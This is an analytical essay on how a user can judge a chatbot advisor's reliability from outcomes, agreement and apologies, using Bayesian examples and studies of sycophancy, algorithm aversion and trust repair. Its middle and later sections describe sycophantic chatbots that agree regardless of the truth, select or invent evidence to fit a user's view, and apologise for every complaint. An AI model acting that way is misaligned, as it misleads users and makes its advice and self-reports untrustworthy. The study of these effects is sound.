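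Over-counting successes could mislead her about the chatbot as well as the job. Suppose she gives every good result of its advice full weight but every bad one only half the weight it deserves. With a poor advisor, the average change in the log of the odds would be

0.52 × 0.109 − 0.48 × 0.134 × 0.5 = 0.025

This is above zero, so her opinion of the poor advisor would improve with experience. After about 119 outcomes she would be 95% sure it was good.

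Applying these experiments to advisors takes some guesswork. Participants learned about symbols, not about whoever recommended the symbols, and the researchers inferred the over-counting from the model that best fitted people's choices. The speed-dating experiment by Ahn and colleagues also showed that following advice doesn't always make people lenient.

Ruth might therefore judge the chatbot too harshly or too leniently. She may be more lenient while she still works at the start-up and wants to believe she chose well, and harsher once it has closed. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test this.

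### Blame when results come late

The difficulty so far has been chance, not delay. Baron and Hershey's participants read the decision and its result together, the coin landed seconds after people placed their bets, and reward-learning tasks normally show each result right after the choice. In the naval battle game studied by Parakh and Feigh, players did have to wait until the end of each game for the final score, but they could watch the battle and a running score in the meantime.

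The delay mattered because the defence advisor and the attack advisor had both contributed to each score, which depended mainly on the timing of the defence and less on the timing of the attack. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence advisor tended to recommend sending them immediately and in groups.

After a bad game, players should therefore have reconsidered the defence advisor's recommendations. Some did change their defence, but often not to the timing that worked best. Many who kept the same defence strategy instead delayed their attack, against the attack advisor's recommendation. They did this much less often after a good game. Parakh and Feigh interpret the delayed attacks as a sign that players blamed the wrong advisor.

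That interpretation is uncertain. The analysis covered only 26 people, all of whom played video games, and Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from how people played. They had asked players how much they trusted each advisor, but did not analyse the answers. A player who holds back aircraft after a heavy loss may have become more cautious without blaming anyone. The researchers also identified the best strategy from the scores in these games, so a better one may have existed.

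Ruth has only one advisor, but she could make a similar mistake about which of its recommendations was bad. Suppose the chatbot reasonably advised her to join the start-up, but later gave her the bad advice to put her savings into the company's shares. When the company closes, she loses her job and her savings. She might decide never to ask the chatbot about jobs again, but keep following its investment advice.

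## Sycophancy and agreement taken as evidence of quality

Ruth learns how a career decision turned out only after months or years, but she knows within seconds whether the chatbot agrees with her. If she understands the subject fairly well, its agreement is some evidence that the chatbot does too. But a sycophantic chatbot can agree with her in every conversation without understanding the subject at all.

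### Why agreement can raise trust

Suppose Ruth is 70% sure that she should join the start-up, and that when she feels this sure of something, she is right 70% of the time. As before, a good chatbot is right on 90% of questions and a poor one on 60%, and neither tends to share her mistakes. By the earlier formula, the rates of agreement are

good chatbot: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

poor chatbot: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

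Each agreement multiplies the odds that the chatbot is good by 0.66 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.22. Ten in a row multiply them by about 7.4, which raises Ruth's confidence that the chatbot is good from 50% to 88%. This follows from Bayes' rule and doesn't require her to be vain or enjoy flattery.

A good chatbot would contradict her about one time in three, and each disagreement would multiply her odds that it was good by 0.34 ÷ 0.46, or 0.74. After ten questions, she would typically be only about 57% sure that it was good. She would therefore trust a good chatbot less than one that always agreed with her.

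Outcomes do little to correct this. The table shows how sure Ruth should be that the chatbot is good after she gets one answer, follows it and sees the result, if she starts at 50% and luck matters as much as in the main example.

| | The result is good | The result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot agreed with her | 57% | 53% |
| The chatbot disagreed and she followed its advice | 46% | 38% |

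If the chatbot agrees with Ruth and the start-up then closes, she should still think slightly better of the chatbot than she did before she asked, because its agreement raised her figure by five points and the bad result lowers it by only two. If it talks her out of joining and she is glad of it two years later, she should still think slightly worse of it.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) argue in *Media Bias and Reputation* that readers can't check most newspaper reports, so they judge a newspaper partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy can then gain by slanting its reports towards its readers' opinions. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* points out that this can happen even if readers don't want confirmation and journalists don't want to promote their own views. The slant can arise even though it may leave everyone worse off, including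 the newspapers.

The model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence of the truth. Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006) reports that it also predicts more slant in stories whose outcomes take time to appear. The same reasoning applies to an advisor who cares only about Ruth's opinion of him. Suppose his evidence makes him 80% sure she is wrong. If she will never learn the right answer, he should agree with her, because agreement multiplies her odds that he is a good advisor by 1.22 and disagreement multiplies them by 0.74. If she will check the answer tomorrow, he should tell her what he thinks, because a right answer multiplies those odds by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.25. Measured by the average change in the log of the odds, honesty serves him better once she has about a one-in-three chance of learning the answer. Ruth can check most payroll questions,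 but she may never find out whether joining the start-up was the better choice.

A chatbot's advice can become slanted in a similar way without a reputational motive. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) traces sycophancy to training on users' feedback, which tends to favour agreeable answers. Someone who rates career advice just after reading it can't take the outcome into account.

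Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that competition between independently owned newspapers can reduce bias. Comparing chatbots may protect Ruth less, because they tend to share the same bias. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, though the imbalance hasn't grown since 2024.

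### Noticing too little disagreement

Suppose Ruth considers a third possibility besides a good chatbot and a poor one: a chatbot that agrees with everything. It would have agreed with her all ten times, whereas a good chatbot would do so only 1.6% of the time (0.66 multiplied by itself ten times). Ten agreements are therefore about 64 times as likely from a chatbot that always agrees as from a good one. Even if Ruth had given this third possibility only a 1% chance and divided the rest equally between good and poor, she should now put it at 53%.

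The answers that raised her trust to 88% now count heavily against the chatbot, only because she has thought of another explanation for them. A simpler check is to look at how often the chatbot agrees with her. She is right 70% of the time, so even a perfect advisor would agree with her only 70% of the time. If a chatbot agrees much more often than that, its accuracy can't explain it.

Most sycophantic chatbots sometimes disagree. Suppose one agrees with Ruth 90% of the time, whatever the right answer is. She would need about 19 questions to reach odds of 19 to 1 that she was using this chatbot rather than a good one. She could ask them in an afternoon, whereas it took 406 outcomes to tell a good chatbot from a poor one by their results.

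This test has weaknesses. Ruth has to know how often she is right, and people who overrate their own judgement expect more agreement. If she believed she was right 95% of the time, she would expect a good chatbot to agree on 86% of questions. After ten agreements, her 1% suspicion should rise to only 8%, and she would be 90% sure that the chatbot was good. A good chatbot will also agree with her more often than the formula suggests if it has heard only her account. Many answers are hard to count as agreement or disagreement, such as one that approves of her plan but mentions two risks.

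Asking the question both ways avoids some of these problems. A chatbot is likely to give an affirming answer whether someone asks if films are getting longer or shorter (Batista and Griffiths, 2026, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*).

### How people rate an advisor that agrees

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of them.

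Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. Those who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the disapproving one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

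Participants also rated the quality of the approving chatbot's replies 9% to 15% higher across the experiments. They trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again, both in the imagined disputes where researchers varied the chatbot's tone and in the real conflicts. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it was only endorsing their side. In one experiment, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the chatbot was objective.

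These results show that people trusted a chatbot that approved of them more than one that disapproved. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison; they had tried neutral replies, but people often took these as approval. The results therefore don't show whether approval raised trust or disapproval lowered it. Each participant also judged the chatbot after a single reply or conversation, so the experiments don't show whether trust would last through weeks of use.

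*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions, with three other versions of it: one instructed to put accuracy first, one to be mildly agreeable and one to be strongly agreeable. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, often a wrong one, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly agreeable one 9%.

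Nearly 400 people then used one of the four versions, either to discuss policies such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But they didn't rate the agreeable versions detectably higher than the ordinary one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest difference.

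Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that trust and perceived competence rose as a chatbot's answers became more validating, then fell when they validated too much. If ordinary chatbots are already about as agreeable as users like, this would explain why the accurate version lost trust and the agreeable ones gained none. It also suggests a limit to Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument, since an advisor that agrees too obviously may lose credibility.

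### Whether users notice

Some users recognise sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users became suspicious when the chatbot praised ordinary questions as brilliant or changed its answer because they had reworded a question. They also compared its answers with other sources and tested it on subjects they knew well.

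One user who was building a start-up deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. This kind of test takes only a few tries. If Ruth knows an idea is bad, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time should accept it only one time in ten. Two such acceptances would be 100 times as likely from a chatbot that always agrees as from a good one. But she can run this test only on subjects where she can already recognise a bad idea, and a chatbot may behave differently on others.

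People who post about sycophancy have usually noticed it, so the forum posts show how users detect it but not how many fail to. Noshin and colleagues also found that some people valued the validation, especially when they were isolated or coping with trauma. For them, recognising sycophancy might not be a reason to trust the chatbot less.

Praise is probably the easiest sign of sycophancy to notice, but it may not be what misleads people. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the balance of arguments for and against a participant's leaning predicted the final choice better than flattery did. A chatbot could stop praising users and still argue for whatever they already think.

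Yuan Sun and Ting Wang studied the effects of agreement and tone separately, using conversations about attitudes towards self-driving cars. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, agreement without flattery increased trust in the AI. Noshin and colleagues report from the same research that agreement in a very friendly tone reduced trust, because people found it insincere. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) warns that agreement without flattery could make people trust chatbots more than their abilities justify. If companies respond to complaints only by removing the compliments, users may trust the same slanted advice more.

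Telling people about sycophancy should help if they haven't thought of it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people who talked about a real conflict to a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI, and a third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth group saw the same warning and also read that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

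The banner that mentioned only AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings reduced trust, perceived objectivity and willingness to use the chatbot again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning reliably changed how strongly participants believed they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot but not how much it influences them. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. With the explicit warnings, participants were less convinced that they were in the right, by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and the confidence intervals allow for a reduction of about 0.2, which would be at least as large as any of the changes in trust. The effects on willingness to repair the relationship were closer to zero.

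Correcting for sycophancy is difficult even for users who believe a warning about it. Ruth might accept that her chatbot agrees with people who are wrong, but she still wouldn't know whether she was wrong about the start-up. To ignore its advice, she would have to go back to what she thought before the conversation, and by then she might find its arguments convincing in their own right.

### How sycophancy can mislead careful reasoners

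Batista and Griffiths used a mathematical model to show that sycophancy can mislead people who have no bias of their own. In the model, a user tells a chatbot what she believes, and the chatbot replies with the kind of evidence she would expect to see if she were right. She mistakes this for a fair sample of the evidence and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. She then states her updated belief, and the process repeats.

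Suppose a thousand people are each 70% sure they should take a similar job, and each voices hope or doubt in proportion to how strongly they believe it. By the end of long conversations, about 700 would be almost certain they should take the job and about 300 almost certain they should turn it down. This split would be the same whether or not the jobs were any good, and the average belief would still be 70%, so as a group they would have learnt nothing.

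To test the model, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a guessing game. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and tried to work out the rule, which was that all three had to be even. In each round they told a chatbot their guess and got another set of numbers. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might get 8, 10 and 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Participants who found the rule |
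|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| As it liked, with instructions to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| As it liked, without special instructions | 5.9% |

The chatbot without special instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, prevented discovery and raised confidence about as much as the version instructed to confirm people's guesses. This may be due more to how GPT-5.1 produces examples than to sycophancy, since numbers that fit the guess are an obvious choice. Adding praise didn't worsen the results. Participants also had only three rounds and couldn't propose their own numbers, though a curious user could.

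Chandra and colleagues developed a more detailed model to explain how long conversations with chatbots can leave people convinced of outlandish ideas. In the model, the user starts undecided about a claim, such as whether vaccines are safe, and states an opinion in each round. The chatbot then receives two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time, and reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing evidence if necessary.

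Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Half of the users became that sure when they assumed the chatbot was impartial but it was sycophantic in every round. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was higher than with an impartial chatbot. Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose facts that supported the user's view.

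They also modelled a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is during the conversation. She is misled much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic. Above 50%, the sycophancy becomes easy to detect, and she is misled less as it increases. It is harder for her to detect when the chatbot reports only selected truths than when it also invents evidence.

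The title of Chandra and colleagues' paper may make ideal reasoners sound more vulnerable than they are. The user who goes badly wrong follows Bayes' rule but has a false belief about the chatbot. If the informed user's assumptions are correct, probability theory implies that she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. But Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small risk affects many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

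If the chatbot is very sycophantic, the informed user learns to disregard it and stays close to 50%, so she avoids being misled but doesn't get the advice she wanted. In the model, she has no other source of information and never sees a result, whereas Ruth could ask a friend or look up the start-up's accounts.

### When sycophantic advice brings choices together

Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who leaned in opposite directions on a decision ended up closer together after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, though they would be expected to end up further apart if they took it at its word. The study gave 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares, how much money to share with a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided straight away, discussed the decision for a few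 minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or discussed it with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who had no conversation. The narrowing was at least marginally significant in 10 of the 30 tasks. The gap widened at that level of significance in only one task, which measured how much people would pay for coffee. Of the 249 researchers who made a prediction, 82% expected the gap to widen.

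The chatbot instructed to encourage people supported the participant's leaning in 77% of its arguments. Talking to it left the gap about the same as having no conversation. Greater sycophancy therefore pushed people towards their initial views, but only enough to cancel the effect of the ordinary advice.

Participants also rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference could be due to chance. These differences are tiny, but they give companies no reason to expect that more sycophancy would please users.

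Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its slant. An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the right answer to a question is yes. Ruth is 70% sure of yes, and a colleague is 70% sure of no. Each asks a chatbot that always agrees with users who are right and agrees with 70% of those who are wrong. The table shows how strongly each would then believe in the right answer, on average.

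| | Ruth | Her colleague | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| After asking, if they know how sycophantic it is | 77% | 46% | 31 points |
| After asking, if they think it is impartial and right 90% of the time | 95% | 27% | 68 points |

If Ruth and her colleague know that the chatbot tends to agree with users, they treat its agreement as weak evidence and its disagreement as strong evidence. Ruth gains a little confidence, and her colleague loses more than she gains, on average, because the chatbot sometimes contradicts him. If they think it is impartial, they read far too much into its agreement, and the same answers move their opinions further apart.

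Several of Conlon and Schwardmann's findings fit this explanation. People's choices moved closer together when the chatbot gave more opposing arguments or stated more facts. On questions with a right answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices also moved closer together among participants who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less, which would make sense if regular use had taught them what to expect.

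Nobody observed participants making the correction. Regular users may differ from other people in many ways, and the researchers didn't randomize the content of the conversations within each version. Most of the tasks had no right answer, so moving closer together wasn't necessarily an improvement. Participants became more confident that they had made the best choice for themselves, but a misleading chatbot might also make its users more confident.

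### What each side can claim

The strongest evidence on each side comes from experiments that asked different questions.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A chatbot that approved of the user and one that disapproved | An ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one and no chatbot |
| Task | Conflicts with other people, real or imagined | 30 decisions, mostly from economics and often with money at stake |
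| Measure | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair the relationship, and trust | Final choices and ratings of the chatbot |
| Main result | Approval left people surer that they were right and more trusting | The ordinary chatbot brought opposite choices closer together |

What each study can show depends mostly on its comparison group. Cheng and colleagues can claim that approval leaves people more convinced of their own side than criticism does, but because every participant received advice, they can't say whether the approving chatbot left people worse off than asking nobody. Conlon and Schwardmann can answer that question for their tasks, since some participants made each decision without a chatbot.

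Their results are also compatible. In both experiments, people who received more support for their initial view stayed closer to it. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot lacked the benefit of the ordinary one, much as Cheng and colleagues would expect. The trust results may fit together because the critical chatbot agreed less than users like and the more sycophantic one agreed slightly more than they like.

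The tasks could matter too. A participant deciding how much to invest may not have thought about it before, and a fact from the chatbot can easily change her mind. Someone who has quarrelled with her sister already has a view of who was to blame, and the chatbot has heard only her account. Cheng and colleagues found that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, so participants had little information they could use to correct those replies. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm in conflicts and matters of identity than it did in their tasks.

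Ruth's decision partly resembles both kinds of task. As in the investment decision, a chatbot could tell her facts she hadn't considered, such as how often small companies fail. As in the quarrel, it depends on her description and can easily find reasons to support what she already wants. Conlon and Schwardmann's result gives her some reason to think asking an ordinary chatbot is better than asking nobody, but their participants chose within minutes among options the experimenters had described in full.

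These experiments also do not show how people come to expect sycophancy. Regular users may have noticed that chatbots rarely contradict them, or learnt about sycophancy from news reports, or they may have been better at weighing advice before they used a chatbot. Only the first would be learning from experience, and it would not depend on how their decisions had turned out.

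## Losing and repairing trust after a bad outcome

Suppose the start-up closes and Ruth goes back to the chatbot that encouraged her to join it. She may trust it much less, then regain some trust after reading its reply. Both changes may have little to do with how good its advice was.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

The best-known experiments on losing trust in a machine predate chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast business students' class ranks using information from their applications. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Participants then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning a $1 bonus for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

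Before choosing, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the right answers, some made 15 forecasts themselves and then saw the right answers, some did both and some did neither. The researchers ran five such studies with 2,367 people. In one, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Two others used a different task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers.

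The model forecast better than people in every study. People's forecasts of students had 15% to 29% more error than the model's, and their airline forecasts had nearly twice the model's error. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better than the human. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people chose the model reliably less often than people who had never seen it perform.

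Dietvorst and colleagues used the term "algorithm aversion" for this preference for a worse human forecaster. They traced it to people losing confidence mostly in the model and not in the human. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who hadn't seen its forecasts and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing a human's larger errors reliably lowered confidence in the human in only one study, where the human was a stranger.

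Some of this loss of confidence was probably justified. The model missed the students' true percentiles by about 23 points on average and would have earned less than $2 of the possible $10, so anyone who expected precision should have thought less of it. Switching to something worse was still a mistake, and Ruth could make it too. She is right on 60% of career questions herself, so relying on her own judgement wouldn't make her more accurate even if the chatbot is the poor one, and would make her much less accurate if it is the good one.

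Participants also faced an all-or-nothing choice. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Chatbot users can always take only part of the advice, so they may be less inclined to abandon a chatbot after an error.

### How reliance recovers over repeated forecasts

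In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller asked 87 British participants to play the manager of a flood-protection organisation deciding how high to stack sandbags beside a river. In each of ten rounds, participants forecast the water level, saw an advisor's forecast, revised their own and then learned the true level. Everyone saw the same advice, but about half believed it came from an algorithm and the rest believed it came from a human expert. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens. The advice in the other nine rounds was good.

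Leffrang and colleagues expected people to turn against the algorithm more than the expert after the first round, but found no reliable difference. Between the second round and the tenth, the weight of advice rose by 28 percentage points more for the algorithm than for the expert. The standard error was 15 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 57 points.

The experiment also can't show how much of the rise in reliance was recovery from the early failure, because it had no comparison group that received good advice in the first round. The screen displayed the advisor's average error over 34 earlier periods as well, which would have helped participants see that the first forecast was unusually bad.

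Ruth has no such record, and her trust could take far longer to recover. If she treats the start-up's closure as proof that the advice was wrong, her odds that the chatbot is good might fall from 1:1 to 1:4. If she then weighs later results correctly, each good one multiplies those odds by only 1.12, so she would need 13 good results in a row to get back to 1:1. Even a good advisor has less than one chance in a thousand of producing that run.

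### When the advice was followed and when it wasn't

A bad outcome can come from rejecting good advice as well as from taking bad advice. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska had 212 people imagine themselves in three stories, about buying airline tickets, a winter jacket and shares. In each story, an AI algorithm or a human expert gave advice, and the outcome was bad. Half the participants read that they had followed advice that proved wrong, and the other half read that they had ignored advice that proved right.

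People who had followed wrong advice were less willing to use the same source again than people who had ignored right advice, averaging 1.95 against 3.75 on a five-point scale. Overall, participants were somewhat more willing to return to the expert than to the AI (3.00 against 2.71). Among those who had followed wrong advice, this gap was small (2.04 against 1.86) and could easily be due to chance. Regret did not depend on the source overall, although the regret scale was unreliable.

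So people didn't blame the advisor for every bad outcome. But the advice they followed was always wrong and the advice they ignored was always right, so Stachowicz and Idzikowska couldn't separate the effect of following the advice from the effect of its being wrong. They also didn't measure trust before the bad news, so they couldn't tell how far it fell.

"Wrong" in these stories meant only that prices had moved the other way. For instance, the advisor recommended waiting to buy tickets, and the fares went up. The forecast could have been sensible and the result unlucky, but the stories gave no odds to judge it by. Participants who had ignored the advice also learned what would have happened if they had followed it, which Ruth could never know about a job she had turned down.

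### Apologies, denials and promises

Trust repair is an advisor's attempt to regain trust after a failure. The advisor may apologise, deny responsibility, explain what happened, promise to do better, or perform well for a while. The classic experiments were about people who had let other people down, so applying the results to chatbots takes some guesswork.

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), 200 students played a manager hiring a tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter mentioned a rumour that the candidate had understated a client's income on a tax return. In one version, the rumour was that she hadn't known the tax rules, and in the other, that she had done it on purpose. She either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. The students then rated her on seven-point scales.

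| Accusation | Response | Her integrity | Willingness to hire her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't know the rules | Apology | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| She didn't know the rules | Denial | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| She did it on purpose | Apology | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| She did it on purpose | Denial | 4.4 | 4.5 |

An apology repaired trust better than a denial after a failure of competence, but a denial worked better after a failure of integrity. Kim and colleagues explain the difference by what people infer from a single act. Competent people sometimes perform badly, so admitting to one error does little damage, and the apology signals that the person will try to improve. But people assume that only dishonest people cheat, so they take a confession to cheating as proof of dishonesty.

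Neither response restored trust completely. In a separate group of 71 students, willingness to hire the candidate averaged about 5.1 before the accusation and 2.6 after it but before she responded. In the main study, it reached only about 4.5 even after the best responses.

Fuoli notes that later experiments have also consistently found denial more effective than apology when people suspect deliberate abuse of trust. In two laboratory studies, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, found that saying nothing is a poor response to either kind of accusation, because it neither disputes guilt nor signals an intention to improve.

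These results could tempt a dishonest advisor to lie. In a second study by Kim and colleagues, 444 students also read an official ruling on the accusation. When the candidate was found guilty of deliberate misreporting, they rated her integrity about equally low whether she had denied it (2.7) or confessed (2.6). They were less willing to hire her if she had lied, but the lie did her little harm on most other measures.

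To see how trust changes with experience, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, had 262 people play seven rounds of a game. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The partner was fictitious and returned nothing in the first two rounds, then $9 in every round after that.

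Before the first two rounds, half the participants received messages falsely promising to return $12. Before the third round, some received an apology, some a promise to return $9 every time, some both and some neither.

Among participants who hadn't received the false messages, the promise raised the share who passed their money in the third round by 58 percentage points. This gain shrank to 15 points by the fifth round and then disappeared, because the partner's good behaviour also won over participants who hadn't received a promise. The apology alone raised the share by only 6 points, which could be due to chance. Among those who had received the false messages, the promise initially raised the share by only about 7 points. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that deception would lower the long-run share who passed their money by 37 points if no promise or apology followed, though they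 projected this from only a few rounds.

The apology may have failed because it came without an explanation or an offer to make up the loss. Schweitzer and colleagues also point out that participants in most earlier studies had only read about a betrayal, whereas theirs had suffered one. *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust* (Tomlinson, 2012) found, in another trust game, that the effect of an apology depended on whether it came with a promise.

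The game made trust easier to recover than it often is in real life. Participants who kept their money still saw what the partner would have returned, so even those who had stopped trusting the partner kept getting evidence. Someone who stops using a chatbot gets no such evidence about it.

Correcting a mistake may not restore trust either. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) studied 157 people in a simulated meeting with a human adviser about their university courses. In half the versions, the adviser failed to notice that one course was invalid. Then either the adviser found the error in a rule book or an AI tool caught it, so every participant left with a valid timetable. People still trusted the adviser less after an error and were less willing to return. They did not trust the AI tool any more for having caught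 it.

The tool was always right, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to an AI system that corrects itself. But if they respond the same way, a company whose chatbot points out its own mistakes could lose users to one whose chatbot doesn't.

### Regaining trust and deserving it

An advisor can regain a user's trust without giving advice good enough to justify it. In the trust game, the partner's promise won over most participants in the third round, before the partner had returned any money. The promise was true only because the researchers had decided it would be, and a partner who meant to go on keeping everything could have sent the same message. The difference between regaining trust and deserving it matters in three situations that Ruth could face.

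#### Good advice and bad luck

Suppose the chatbot had asked about the start-up's revenue, warned Ruth that the company might well close, and recommended the job because she had enough savings to take the risk. If the company then closes, the advice doesn't need correcting, though outcome bias may make Ruth trust the chatbot much less.

Recommendations that turn out badly were often right. In the main example, even if Ruth doesn't know whether her chatbot is good or poor, there is a two-in-three chance that a recommendation that turned out badly was right. If the chatbot is good, the chance is 86%.

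Apologising for the advice would mislead her by admitting to a mistake the chatbot hadn't made. It could also backfire in some cases. When the ruling in the accountant experiment cleared the candidate of deliberate misreporting, participants rated her integrity at 5.3 if she had denied the charge but only 3.4 if she had apologised. A needless apology for not knowing the rules hardly harmed the candidate. If people judge chatbots the same way, a company risks little by having its chatbot apologise for errors of competence it never made.

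The chatbot could accurately deny making a mistake, but a poor chatbot could say the same thing. Ruth would learn more from rereading the original conversation, which includes the warning and the reasons for accepting the risk.

#### Poor advice and a fluent apology

In the original example, the chatbot didn't ask about revenue. Suppose Ruth complains, and it apologizes, says it should have asked about the company's finances, and says it will be more careful in future. Its self-criticism is correct. Ruth feels understood and asks it about her next job.

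If this is the poor chatbot, it is still right on only 60% of career questions, however well it apologises. On any kind of question Ruth would get right 70% of the time on her own, she would get one fewer right in every ten, on average, by always following it.

An apology from a human adviser might be a sign of change, because people can learn from their mistakes. But Ruth's complaint does not retrain the model. The chatbot may save a note to ask her about revenue next time, which would be an improvement. It would not necessarily get better at judging whether a company with that revenue will last. Another user who asks about a similar job may get the same poor advice.

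#### An apology for every complaint

A sycophantic chatbot may apologise whenever a user blames it, because accepting blame is a way of agreeing with her. She then can't tell from the apology whether it made a mistake.

After the start-up closes, Ruth should put the chance that the advice was wrong at one in three. Suppose she complains to a chatbot that apologises after 95% of justified complaints but only 10% of unfounded ones. An apology should raise that chance to 83%, and a refusal should lower it to about 3%. If the chatbot apologises 95% of the time whether or not the complaint is justified, the chance stays at one in three after an apology.

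An apology that carries information should make Ruth think less of the chatbot's advice, even if the apology is meant to win back her trust. If good and poor chatbots are equally honest about their mistakes, her confidence that hers is good should fall from 47% to 27% when it apologises. She would have some reason to value its honesty, but she would also know that it had probably advised her badly.

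Ruth can test whether her chatbot apologizes even when it is right by complaining about an answer she knows is correct. If it apologizes for a correct calculation of someone's holiday pay, she has little reason to take its apology about the start-up seriously.

### What an informative response would contain

A chatbot's response to a bad outcome is informative only if it depends on whether the advice was wrong. The chatbot should therefore judge its advice by what it and Ruth knew when she asked, and tell her if it thinks the advice was sound, even when she is angry about the result. If it gave her odds then, it should repeat them unchanged.

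If the advice was wrong, the chatbot should identify the mistake precisely enough for Ruth to check. She can confirm "I never asked about the company's revenue" by rereading the conversation, but "I should have been more careful" could apply to any failure. The chatbot should also point out other advice that may contain the same mistake. If it overlooked the company's finances when it recommended the job, its later suggestion to buy the company's shares needs another look.

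Ruth also needs to know what has changed since then. Often nothing will have, and she should expect similar mistakes on similar questions. Any promise should be specific enough for her to notice if the chatbot breaks it, such as a promise to ask about revenue before recommending any small company. The players could likewise tell whether their partner had kept a promise to return $9.

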